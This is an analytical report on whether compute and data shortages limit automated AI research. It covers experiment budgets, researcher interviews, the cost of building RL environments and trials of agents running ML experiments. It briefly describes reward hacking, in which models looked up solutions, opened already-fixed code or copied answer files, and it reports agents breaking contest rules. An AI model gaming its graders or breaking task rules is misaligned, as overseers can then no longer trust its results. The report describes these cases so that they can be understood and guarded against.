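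Testing ideas took less than 90% of OpenAI's research compute spending, because the money spent outside the final runs also paid for generating training data, basic research and models that the company never released. Denain and Wu add that the figures measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so their share of the operations is smaller than their share of the spending.

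The evidence for 2025 is thinner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development and serving users. It also reports that OpenAI's planned $50 billion for 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 compute budget, which implies about $8 billion for research and development in 2025. These figures don't separate experiments from final runs, but the title of Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* indicates that OpenAI's main model of 2025 took a smaller training run than its predecessor. If OpenAI spent no more on final runs than the year before, their share of research and development spending fell to about 6%.

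AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts a different division of compute in future. A leading company that automates its research would use 35% of all its compute for experiments, 20% for generating training data and 20% for training runs. These figures are part of a scenario, not measurements, but they show that people who expect very fast progress also expect experiments to need a great deal of compute.

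OpenAI could have trained a larger model in 2024 by cutting its experiments, but chose not to, which suggests it valued another dollar of testing at least as much as another dollar of final training. Still, if better methods had let it learn as much from half of the $4.5 billion it spent outside final runs, the savings would have paid for more than five runs the size of GPT-4.5.

### What AI researchers expected

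Forethought, a research organisation, published interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, conducted in March 2024, before AI agents could do much research. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 AI copies replacing each employee, each with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. This would give the company 900 times as much research labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on extra chips, so they wouldn't take compute from experiments.

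Forethought summarises the answers as progress 2 to 20 times faster. Most of the researchers said the main limit was the time experiments take to run, and one said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. The individual estimates differed widely. The last three columns of the table below each show how much one improvement alone would speed up the experimental part of a project.

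| Researcher | Overall pace of progress | No bugs | Better experiment design | Smaller runs where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× for the next three years' worth of progress, 3× for thirty | 1.3× | 1.15× | 1.05× |
| 2 | About 3× | 1.5–2× | Less than from removing bugs | More than from removing bugs |
| 3 | 20× | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× |
| 4 | 10× for three years' worth, about 3× for ten | 2–5× | 2–5× | "Massively" faster |
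| 5 | 3× for three years' worth, 5–10× for ten | 1.05× | 1.1–1.15× | 1.15–1.2× |

The five researchers agreed that 900 times the labour would produce far less than 900 times the progress. They disagreed about how much more a company could learn from the same chips. Researcher 3 thought smaller runs alone could speed up experiments tenfold, while Researcher 1 expected 5%. Researcher 4 expected the speed-up to fade after an initial burst, and Researcher 5 expected it to grow. Because the sample was only five people from the interviewers' own networks, the range of answers is more informative than any average.

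The scenario was generous in ignoring the chips needed to run the 900-fold workforce, some of which a real company would have to take from its experiment budget. But it assumed the workers were no more skilled than the people they replaced, so the answers can't account for agents with better research judgement than any human. The researchers also pointed out that such a company could use its agents to earn money and buy more compute, which the question didn't allow for.

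For a report published in August 2024, Owen of Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers, four of whom had helped develop large language models. He asked how much of their own work AI might automate within five years, rather than how fast the whole field would move. Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions, which could automate half or more of their work. Two expected modest help, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% "pretty optimistic". The other four expected better assistants but little full automation.

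All eight thought coding and debugging would be easier to automate than forming hypotheses or interpreting results. Three named compute as a practical obstacle, because if agents needed a lot of it, companies might prefer to use it for experiments and larger models. Owen cautions that hours saved don't translate directly into faster projects. Choosing a direction takes little time compared with coding, but a bad choice can waste the whole project.

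These are opinions about systems that did not yet exist, and some are already out of date. The agents in AISI's November 2026 primer are close to what Owen's two most optimistic researchers predicted, though less than half of the five years has passed. The views on compute have probably held up better, because a training run takes the same time whether an agent or a person starts it, although agents could change how many runs a project needs.

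For a later and larger study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at frontier companies and four who had left such companies. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews, and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce ideas in bulk. The sample isn't representative, because most of the 182 people invited didn't take part.

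### Saving compute on each test

The most straightforward way to save compute is to catch bugs before a run. Forethought's interviewees said that teams already find most bugs in small runs, so large runs lose little time to them. Catching bugs earlier would help small runs more, especially in reinforcement learning, where mistakes are common. One researcher also counted a badly framed question as a bug. A bug-free experiment that answers the wrong question wastes all of its compute, so an agent that prevented such mistakes would save far more than one that only fixed code.

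Some faults appear only in large training runs. During the GPT-4.5 run, OpenAI's staff traced a crash that happened only once every hundred or thousand steps. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes a rare fault in a basic addition routine that produced wrong results without any warning and took extensive work to isolate. Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3's final run after 1 trillion of its planned 11 trillion tokens. A test on a few chips can't reproduce every fault that appears on tens of thousands, though more careful checking would catch some of these problems earlier.

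Choosing better experiments could save more compute, though there is less agreement about how much. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that good researchers already choose nearly as well as they can, because experimental results are noisy and past experiments are a limited guide to new ones. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than all the rest, so even a modest improvement in choosing would make a large difference. A participant in the study by Field and colleagues also thought that most ideas are mediocre and a few are very valuable, but was less hopeful about identifying the valuable ones, because experts with decades of experience struggle to spot them and AI models tend to learn what is typical in their data rather than what is exceptional.

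Choosing better which ideas to test can also move the compute shortage to a later stage. Suppose 20 of the 4,000 ideas in the budget example are valuable, and all 20 reach the 30 large tests. Agents then propose 8,000 ideas of the same average quality and discard half of them untested, losing only a tenth of the valuable ones. The company still runs 4,000 small tests, but they now include 36 valuable ideas, 80% more than before. Because it can afford only 30 large tests, it can confirm at most 30 of these ideas, 50% more than before. To use the other six, it would have to trust the results at 1% or buy more compute.

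## Why domain data is scarce

AI companies need training data no matter how many chips they have, and they are short of two kinds. A shortage of the public text from which models first learn language limits how far companies can enlarge their datasets. Companies also have too little domain data, which limits the kinds of work a model learns to do well.

### The stock of public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for training on the same text several times. Their 80% interval for when AI companies would use up this stock ran from 2026 to 2032.

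The date depends partly on how companies spend their compute. With the same amount, a company can train a large model on less text or a small model on more. Small models are cheaper to run, so companies often *overtrain*, which means training a model on more text than is optimal for its size under the scaling law. Villalobos and colleagues projected that the stock would last until 2027 if companies overtrained by a factor of five, but only until 2025 if the factor was 100. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, estimates that frontier models are overtrained by a factor of up to 100. Some companies may therefore have reached the limit already, though they rarely publish the size of their datasets.

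New text is being written too slowly to close the gap. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pre-training compute grows fourfold. Under the rule that models and datasets should grow in equal proportion, four times the compute requires twice the text each year.

Forecasts of when the text will run out have been wrong before. In 2022, Villalobos's group expected companies to use up high-quality text by 2024. It later raised its estimate of the stock because of two findings by other researchers. Carefully filtered web pages can train models better than books and papers do, and models can train on the same text more than once without much loss.

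Running out of text would also do less damage than it might seem. In the corrected scaling law from Besiroglu and colleagues, the error from limited text is 0.075 for Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and 0.011 for the full stock of 300 trillion. An extremely large model trained on that stock would therefore have only about 7% of Chinchilla's avoidable error. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that by enlarging their models while the stock of text stays fixed, companies could gain as much as they normally would from 100 times more compute, or almost three years of growth at fivefold a year. Both calculations extend formulas far beyond the training runs used to fit them.

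### Reusing the same text

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much a model gains from reading the same text again. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on one to 16 passes over a set of web text. For each run with repeated text, they calculated how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. For example, if two passes over a billion tokens give the same loss as one pass over 1.9 billion, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one.

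A second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of fresh text, so it was nearly as good as new material. Later passes added less. The number of passes at which repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, was roughly:

R = 2.7 × (D / N)^0.24

Here D includes repeated tokens, and N is the number of parameters. R is between five and six at 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the scaling law's recommendation, and about ten at 300 tokens per parameter. With repeated text worth half as much as fresh text on average, five passes are worth three times the original text, because the first pass counts fully and the other four count half. This is within the two- to fivefold allowance for reuse that Villalobos and colleagues already included in their figure of 300 trillion tokens, so reuse can't increase that figure again.

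Repeating training text too many times can make a model worse. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss. The models had begun to overfit, learning the details of their training text at the expense of patterns that hold elsewhere. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes an older formula that cannot predict this harm, because in it each extra pass adds less than the one before and the total benefit approaches a ceiling but never falls. With 500 million tokens of text, the model predicted to perform best had 164 million parameters and made 5.3 passes. Within the range tested, any further compute was predicted to make the result worse.

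Better training methods can delay this. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With standard methods, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small and so discourages overfitting. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a technique called *ensembling*. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than they estimated a single, infinitely large model would.

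The standard method would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to match the two changes combined. A company wouldn't have to run the whole ensemble for its customers, because a single small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the benefit.

The 5.17 figure is an estimate of what the methods would achieve with unlimited compute, and 200 million tokens is less than a millionth of the estimated stock of text. Kim and colleagues expect the advantage to persist with larger datasets, but nobody knows whether it would hold at frontier scale. The methods save text by using more compute, so they would help least at a company short of both text and compute.

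### What domain data consists of

A model can have a low average loss on public text and still lack what it needs for a particular job. Medical textbooks are public, but there are few public records of a doctor's full work on a difficult case, including the wrong guesses and the test that ruled them out. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists medicine, mathematics, high-quality code and languages other than English among the areas where data is acutely scarce. It also argues that data, not compute, will be the limit in the long run.

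The most familiar form of domain data is an expert's worked answer, which the model learns to imitate. A company can also record people at work, capturing every click and command, to show how they get from a request to a finished result. For a graded task, the model can find its own solution as long as someone can score it, so nobody has to demonstrate one. An expert may write a worked answer in an afternoon, but a measurement such as the result of a drug trial doesn't exist until someone has run the trial.

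### Building one reinforcement-learning environment

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain describe how companies build reinforcement-learning environments, based on interviews with 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies. One example is a copy of a spreadsheet program, which a company could use to train a model for office work.

Someone writes each task as an instruction, such as to make a table of revenue by region from a file of raw sales data. Writing it depends more on knowing what an accounts department would ask for than on knowing machine learning.

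Engineers build a copy of the program, load it with files and decide which actions the model can take, such as clicking, typing or running code. The copy has to behave like the original, but one researcher complained that many of the website copies on offer have too many bugs to be useful.

The **grader** is a program that compares the model's table with a correct one. A memo about the sales figures would have no single correct answer, so another model might score it against a list of criteria, called a *rubric*.

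A training task has to be the right difficulty for the model. Training compares many attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if all of them fail or all of them succeed. Several of the people interviewed wanted the model to succeed at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never succeeds, a second expert may have to solve the task without seeing the answer, to prove that it is possible.

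Tasks need checks against cheating because a model can learn to get a high score without doing the work, which is known as *reward hacking*. In coding tasks, models have looked up the solution or opened a later version of the code where someone had already fixed the bug. In the spreadsheet task, the model might find the file with the correct table and copy it. The builders have to study the model's attempts, close each loophole and test again, often many times.

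A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Each task usually costs another $200 to $2,000, and a buyer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much. If the spreadsheet copy costs $20,000 and supports 300 tasks at $1,000 each, the total is $320,000, with $300,000 of it for the tasks.

Training on the tasks can cost more than making them. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per task. A company that uses each task in five training runs would spend $2,400 per task on compute, or $720,000 for all 300 tasks. Mechanize builds environments, so it gains if customers decide expensive tasks are worth the money. A company that can run its model for $5 per million tokens would spend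 $240,000, or $800 per task. A badly made task could still waste nearly as much in compute as a typical task costs to make.

### What AI companies spend on data

More than 35 companies have been founded to sell environments, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*. OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies at about $20,000 each, so a hundred cost only about $2 million. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

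Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data, is an example of how fast this market is growing. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT.

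Compute still costs far more than environments. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At that rate, $1 billion a year for environments would be about a twelfth of what Anthropic spends on compute for those three uses. This comparison leaves out what a company spends on making its own data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in July 2026, cites guesses that generating data takes about 20% of AI companies' compute.

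Villalobos and colleagues expected companies to spend more on data than on compute if data became the bottleneck. Data spending hasn't overtaken compute spending, which is some evidence that data isn't yet the bottleneck for AI as a whole. But it could also mean that spending more wouldn't get companies much more good data. The head of one environment company told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Contractors may, for example, ask a chatbot for the answers.

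In some specialities, experts are scarce. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several frontier companies, told Transformer that only a limited number of top "red teamers", people who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, are available to hire. AI companies can probably buy ordinary office tasks in large numbers at $200 to $2,000 each, but not tasks that only a few hundred people in the world could write.

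### Why coding and mathematics came first

A mathematics task needs only a problem and an answer that a program can check, with no simulated software. Software projects often come with tests that show within minutes whether a change works. Companies that build AI also employ many programmers, so they already have software experts on staff.

When solutions are easy to check, a model can produce its own training material. Suppose it solves a type of problem 5% of the time. In 64 independent attempts, it has a 96% chance of finding at least one correct solution, which a program can pick out for the model to learn from. Without a checker, the company would have about three correct solutions mixed in with 61 incorrect ones and no easy way to tell them apart.

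Now suppose the model has to choose treatments for cancer patients. The results arrive months or years later, and hospitals keep the records private. A patient may do badly after the best possible treatment, so the outcome doesn't show whether the choice was right. The model also can't treat the same patient 64 times and compare the results. The company could ask specialists to grade written treatment plans, but then the model would learn to write plans that specialists approve of, which may not be the plans that work best for patients.

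Most work falls between these two extremes. A program can check an expense report or an updated customer record almost as easily as code, once someone has built a copy of the software. The people Barber and Denain interviewed expected such office tasks, along with longer coding tasks, to be among the main areas of growth. Even in coding, tests can check only part of the job, since some programs that pass the same tests are much easier to maintain than others.

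### Is software progress really data progress?

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the progress that compute can't explain comes from better data. Forecasters often attribute all of it to better algorithms. His main example compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Alibaba's newer Qwen3. He writes that their designs are almost identical, but that Qwen3 performs far better because its developers trained it on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. He compares this training to coaching a child intensively for an exam.

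Millidge says he is relying on his experience in the field and offers no detailed evidence. As a test, he suggests training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment much like this. The researchers took a published model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved results as much as training with 12.0 times the compute, and switching to the 2025 model design was equivalent to 3.7 times the compute. Changing both at once was equivalent to about 15 times the compute over the six years, or 1.57 times a year, which is less than the factor of 44 from multiplying the separate gains.

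The largest of these training runs used about 1/60,000 of Chinchilla's compute, and both results could differ at frontier scale. Small models have little capacity to spare for useless text, so they gain more from carefully chosen data. Many changes in model design help keep very large training runs stable, and small runs can't show that benefit. The experiment is good evidence that better data mattered a great deal for small models, but weak evidence that it mattered more than better algorithms at the frontier.

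Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, makes a related argument in *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 Interconnects essay on why he doesn't expect an intelligence explosion. He says AI companies treat well-known benchmarks as training goals and spend up to millions of dollars on data that looks almost identical to the test questions. A benchmark score may therefore rise quickly only because a company bought data for that skill. He also thinks data research depends on intuition and lucky finds, which would make it hard to automate.

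Even if Millidge and Lambert are right, progress doesn't have to be slow. The text collections in the experiment were mostly different selections from the same web crawl, and researchers improved them by trying out filters and keeping the ones that worked. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a comment by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who points out that automated researchers could do this testing too. This kind of progress depends on research labour and experiment compute, and agents could speed it up until there was little left to gain from filtering.

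Agents can't similarly speed up the work of doctors and lawyers who write tasks. Millidge thinks the need for so much of this work suggests that current models lack an essential ability to learn. Paying experts to cover every human skill would be slow and very expensive, and he now expects human-level AI somewhat later than before.

Better algorithms may also let companies get more out of the data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues cite the finding by Ho and colleagues that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning that it has the same effect as enlarging the dataset. If that continues, a fixed amount of data needn't hold models back. But Ho and colleagues' estimate counted better text as algorithmic progress, so some of the gains attributed to algorithms may have come from better data.

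### Ways around the shortage

The July 2026 article in Transformer describes the dispute over how long a lack of data could delay very rapid progress. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects automated AI research to find an algorithm that learns about as efficiently as people. A teenager needs around 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, while Waymo needed vastly more data to train its self-driving cars. Davidson thinks an algorithm that could quickly master several kinds of computer-based work would then need only a small sample of human-made tasks for each new field.

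Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, replies that AI systems would need scarce data to become good AI researchers in the first place. People learn from experience how to choose between research projects or run a huge computing cluster, and they have written down little of this knowledge. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He expects that a company would first need months of recordings, that the first attempt to train on them would fail, and that delays like these would add several years to the process.

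Experiments by Kim and colleagues give Davidson's side some support. The researchers took a model already trained on general text and trained it further on mathematical text. Using repeated passes and an ensemble, they did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion, and they put the gain in data efficiency at 17.5-fold. A similar gain in law or medicine would make a small collection of expert work much more valuable. But mathematics already has plenty of good text to learn from. Reed's point concerns knowledge that nobody has recorded, so even a more efficient algorithm would have no data to learn it from.

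Companies could also have AI systems make the missing tasks, as did the employee who told the CSET workshop about his thousand environments. This should work well for software, because a copy of a spreadsheet program can behave exactly like the original. A simulated negotiation, however, is only as realistic as the model's understanding of how people negotiate. Sceptics quoted by Transformer see a catch-22, since models would need to understand messy situations before they could create good training data about them. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. In fields that depend on measurements, someone has to produce new results in the physical world, possibly with agents' help.

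Using models as graders would save experts' time. A lawyer could write a rubric for contract summaries once, requiring for example that each summary give the notice period and any penalties, and a model could apply it to thousands of attempts. The rubric would work best for points that are easy to check, and would help less in deciding whether a summary had picked out what mattered most to the client. Lambert thought in 2025 that language models were not much better than people at judging between responses. The model being trained may also learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

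Companies would need much less domain data if training on checkable tasks also improved a model's judgement in other fields. Some skills do carry over. Lambert says his team got lucky while training the open model Tülu 3, when a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved mathematics and reasoning. But those gains were in checkable tasks, whereas medicine and law would need training on checkable tasks to improve work that is harder to check.

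Other evidence suggests that transfer is limited. The head of one environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve other abilities less than other tasks do. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports that models trained on a collection that included scientific papers, legal opinions, patents and code did worse on general English questions than models trained on ordinary web pages. The researchers suspect that little of the specialised material helped with those questions. This result comes from pre-training very small models, though, and reinforcement learning on large ones may work differently. A more direct test would be to train a capable model further on only mathematics and code, then have specialists compare its medical or legal work before and after.

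## What agents achieve when they run machine-learning experiments

AI research shares some features that make coding and mathematics easy for models to learn. Most experiments run entirely on computers, and a program can often score the result within minutes. Agents can therefore already carry out thousands of machine-learning experiments with little help. Their results depend heavily on how many resources each experiment needs and whether someone has given them a score to improve.

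### One turn of the loop

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released *autoresearch*, a small program that shows how an experimenting agent works (Karpathy, 2026). The agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score improved, discards it if not, and then tries another.

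For example, the agent might propose lowering the learning rate more slowly. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. The agent edits a few lines of code, runs the training and compares the final loss with the best one so far. If the new loss is lower, the edit stays and the next proposal builds on it. Hugging Face's team improved its baseline in much the same way, but people chose what to try.

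A five-minute training run on one H100 chip costs about 20 cents, at a little over $2 an hour. The agent also needs inference compute to read the code and earlier results and to write the next change. Training takes up most of the time, and the agent can finish at most 12 runs an hour, or about 100 overnight.

Harder tasks cost more per turn. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), a report by a company that builds tools for automated research, describes two agents that made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. They used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips and 23.9 billion tokens, or 1.4 chip-hours and 2.4 million tokens per run. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, each run cost $3.50 in chip time. The token cost is harder to estimate because the count includes text the models had already processed, which is cheaper to process again.

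### Finding improvements by trial and error

In *The Karpathy Loop*, Kahn (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that made training faster. Together, they sped up training of a larger but still small model by 11%. If every experiment took the full five minutes on one H100, all 700 would cost about $130 in chip time.

The check on a second model matters because two runs of the same code can end with slightly different losses if they start from different random numbers. If 680 of the 700 changes did nothing, but one in 50 of these scored better by luck, the agent would keep about 14 useless changes along with the real improvements. Luck alone is unlikely to produce an 11% gain on a different model, though some of the 20 changes may have contributed nothing to it.

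Some critics told Karpathy that he had only rediscovered AutoML, a set of older methods that also run repeated experiments to find better model designs and settings. AutoML systems mostly make random changes or follow evolutionary rules. Karpathy replied that a language model is far more powerful because it can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve combines a language model with evolutionary search. The model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the new versions, and the search builds on the better ones. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists AlphaEvolve with other projects that rely on automatic scoring. AlphaEvolve's successes include results on mathematical problems and faster low-level code for AI chips.

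Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a speed test that the company repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

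These results show that Claude became much better at this task within a year, but they don't mean AI research as a whole could go 52 times faster. The code still trains the same small model, and Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* notes that the test runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. Anthropic also doesn't report what a person could achieve in a week. A 52-fold gain is possible only if the original code is very slow.

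### People and agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors tuned the code, setting 77 records and cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

The contest's official history credits AI agents with four of the records, each shared with a person. All four were fairly modest improvements, such as more efficient use of memory. One agent discovered that the program had been ignoring one of its settings for months. People contributed the deepest ideas, including Muon, a new *optimiser* (the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each training step). Developers later used Muon to train the much larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

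Four records are too few to conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because many recent human records were modest too. It is also unclear how closely people directed the agents and how many attempts failed.

Whether agents or human experts do better can depend on the budget. In 2024, METR's RE-Bench gave both the same seven research-engineering problems, and the agents did better than the experts on small budgets and worse on large ones. Prime Intellect mentions that METR later ran six agents on the speedrun, each with a limit of five days and $10,000, including chips. Starting from a record set in March 2026, Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster.

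People seem to need roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. At that rate, Opus 4.8 was at least as cost-effective as people up to about $3,300 of spending. This break-even point is very uncertain, falling to $120 if people need only $1,000 for each 1% and rising to $14,400 if they need $10,000.

Most of the agents spent 70 to 90% of their money running experiments, partly because they used their chips wastefully. Two of the most successful human contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one of them said ideas were the bottleneck. So people were not short of compute at this small scale.

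Agents achieved a 52-fold speed-up in one case and a 1.5% speed-up in another, which suggests that they gain far more from code that nobody has tuned. The tasks and models differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. A frontier company's main training code has probably had at least as much expert attention as the speedrun's, so gains there are more likely to be small.

### Recombining known ideas

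The two agents that made 10,000 runs for Prime Intellect, one using GPT-5.5 and the other Opus 4.7, were competing in another version of the speedrun. Contestants in this version mainly change the optimiser and the training settings, and try to reach the target loss in as few steps as possible. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

The agents made this progress by combining and tuning published methods. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The company's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules, become stuck on one method or needed a restart.

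The agents made mistakes that a good researcher would try to avoid. They sometimes tested a new optimiser without first tuning its learning rate, then dropped it when it did badly. They kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. In one case, removing components and readjusting settings saved about 20 steps. The Opus agent also kept stopping to ask for directions, despite instructions to carry on, and spent about 22 hours idle in its first session.

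In August 2026, the company reported a larger test of 18 models, with 153 runs. Each run had eight H200 chips and no internet access. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the best result a human had claimed by then was 2,600. The table below gives the best result for six of the models and, in the last column, the share of the 690-step gap that each one closed.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run | Share of gap closed |
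|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 81.7% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8.1% |

Anthropic's Fable 5 did best even when Prime Intellect compared the models after equal time or an equal number of experiments. About half of its improvement came on the first day and the other half took more than a week, so returns diminished, at least for one agent working on one small problem.

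Nearly all the models came up with similar ideas, but the stronger ones ran better experiments. They repeated tests with borderline results, removed components that no longer helped, and returned to old ideas after changing the rest of the method. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that had each done harm alone, in case they helped together. Better experimental technique can therefore produce more progress with the same chips.

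None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and some of the winning ideas may have come from the models' training data. Luck also affected the results, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs of each model and continued only the most promising one. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day. Fewer steps don't always mean less compute, since some optimisers need more calculation at each step.

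Agents did much worse in another test. According to Prime Intellect, the company Intology gave them about 2.7 days on eight H100 chips, also without internet access, and they recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. The tests differed in length and design, so the share of human progress that agents recover probably depends heavily on the starting point and the models used.

### An open problem with an automatic score

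In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents had more freedom as they tried to find out how a weak AI model could train a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another.

The score measured how much of the gap the agents could close between what the weak model achieved by itself and what the strong model achieved after training on correct answers. If these results were 60% and 80%, a method that got the strong model to 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the actual gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97%.

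The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per hour. Two people working normal hours for a week would put in about 80 hours, roughly a tenth as much. The agents still achieved something the people hadn't. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses in its products.

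### Research questions without a score

Many research projects begin without a score to improve. Researchers have to decide what evidence would answer the question, notice when an approach is failing and judge whether a result is worth publishing.

One way to test agents on such work is to submit their papers to academic conferences. In 2025, a system called AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Conference decisions also involve a lot of chance. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

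Kirgis and colleagues instead took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. They gave each question to an agent and asked researchers who had written the original paper, and had spent months on the question, to review the agent's work. The agent couldn't find their answer online. One question was about the personas, or characters, that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the data in a table has changed enough to make a model's predictions unreliable.

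Both agents used Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to run the model, separate credits for chips, and full web access. Each agent could also hand work to helper agents and send drafts to an AI reviewer and three outside reviewing tools. The six days included 24 hours that Kirgis and colleagues added after both agents handed in drafts that their own reviewer had rejected.

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and wrote complete papers. The only technical fault they couldn't fix was a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses were similar to their own early ideas.

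Even so, the authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the persona paper got a 2 and the data paper got a 1. The reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments, the lack of a substantial new contribution and the dense writing. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to get them rejected without review.

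The main problem was that the agents gave up on good ideas too soon. The persona agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods. When a quick test of the first gave some positive results, it dropped the other two and stopped exploring after only five hours. The data agent considered six approaches and ruled out all of them within 14 hours, using tests that were too small to be convincing. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of looking for a better approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work.

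The AI reviewer each agent could consult never recommended acceptance. It noticed many of the faults the human reviewers later found, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool.

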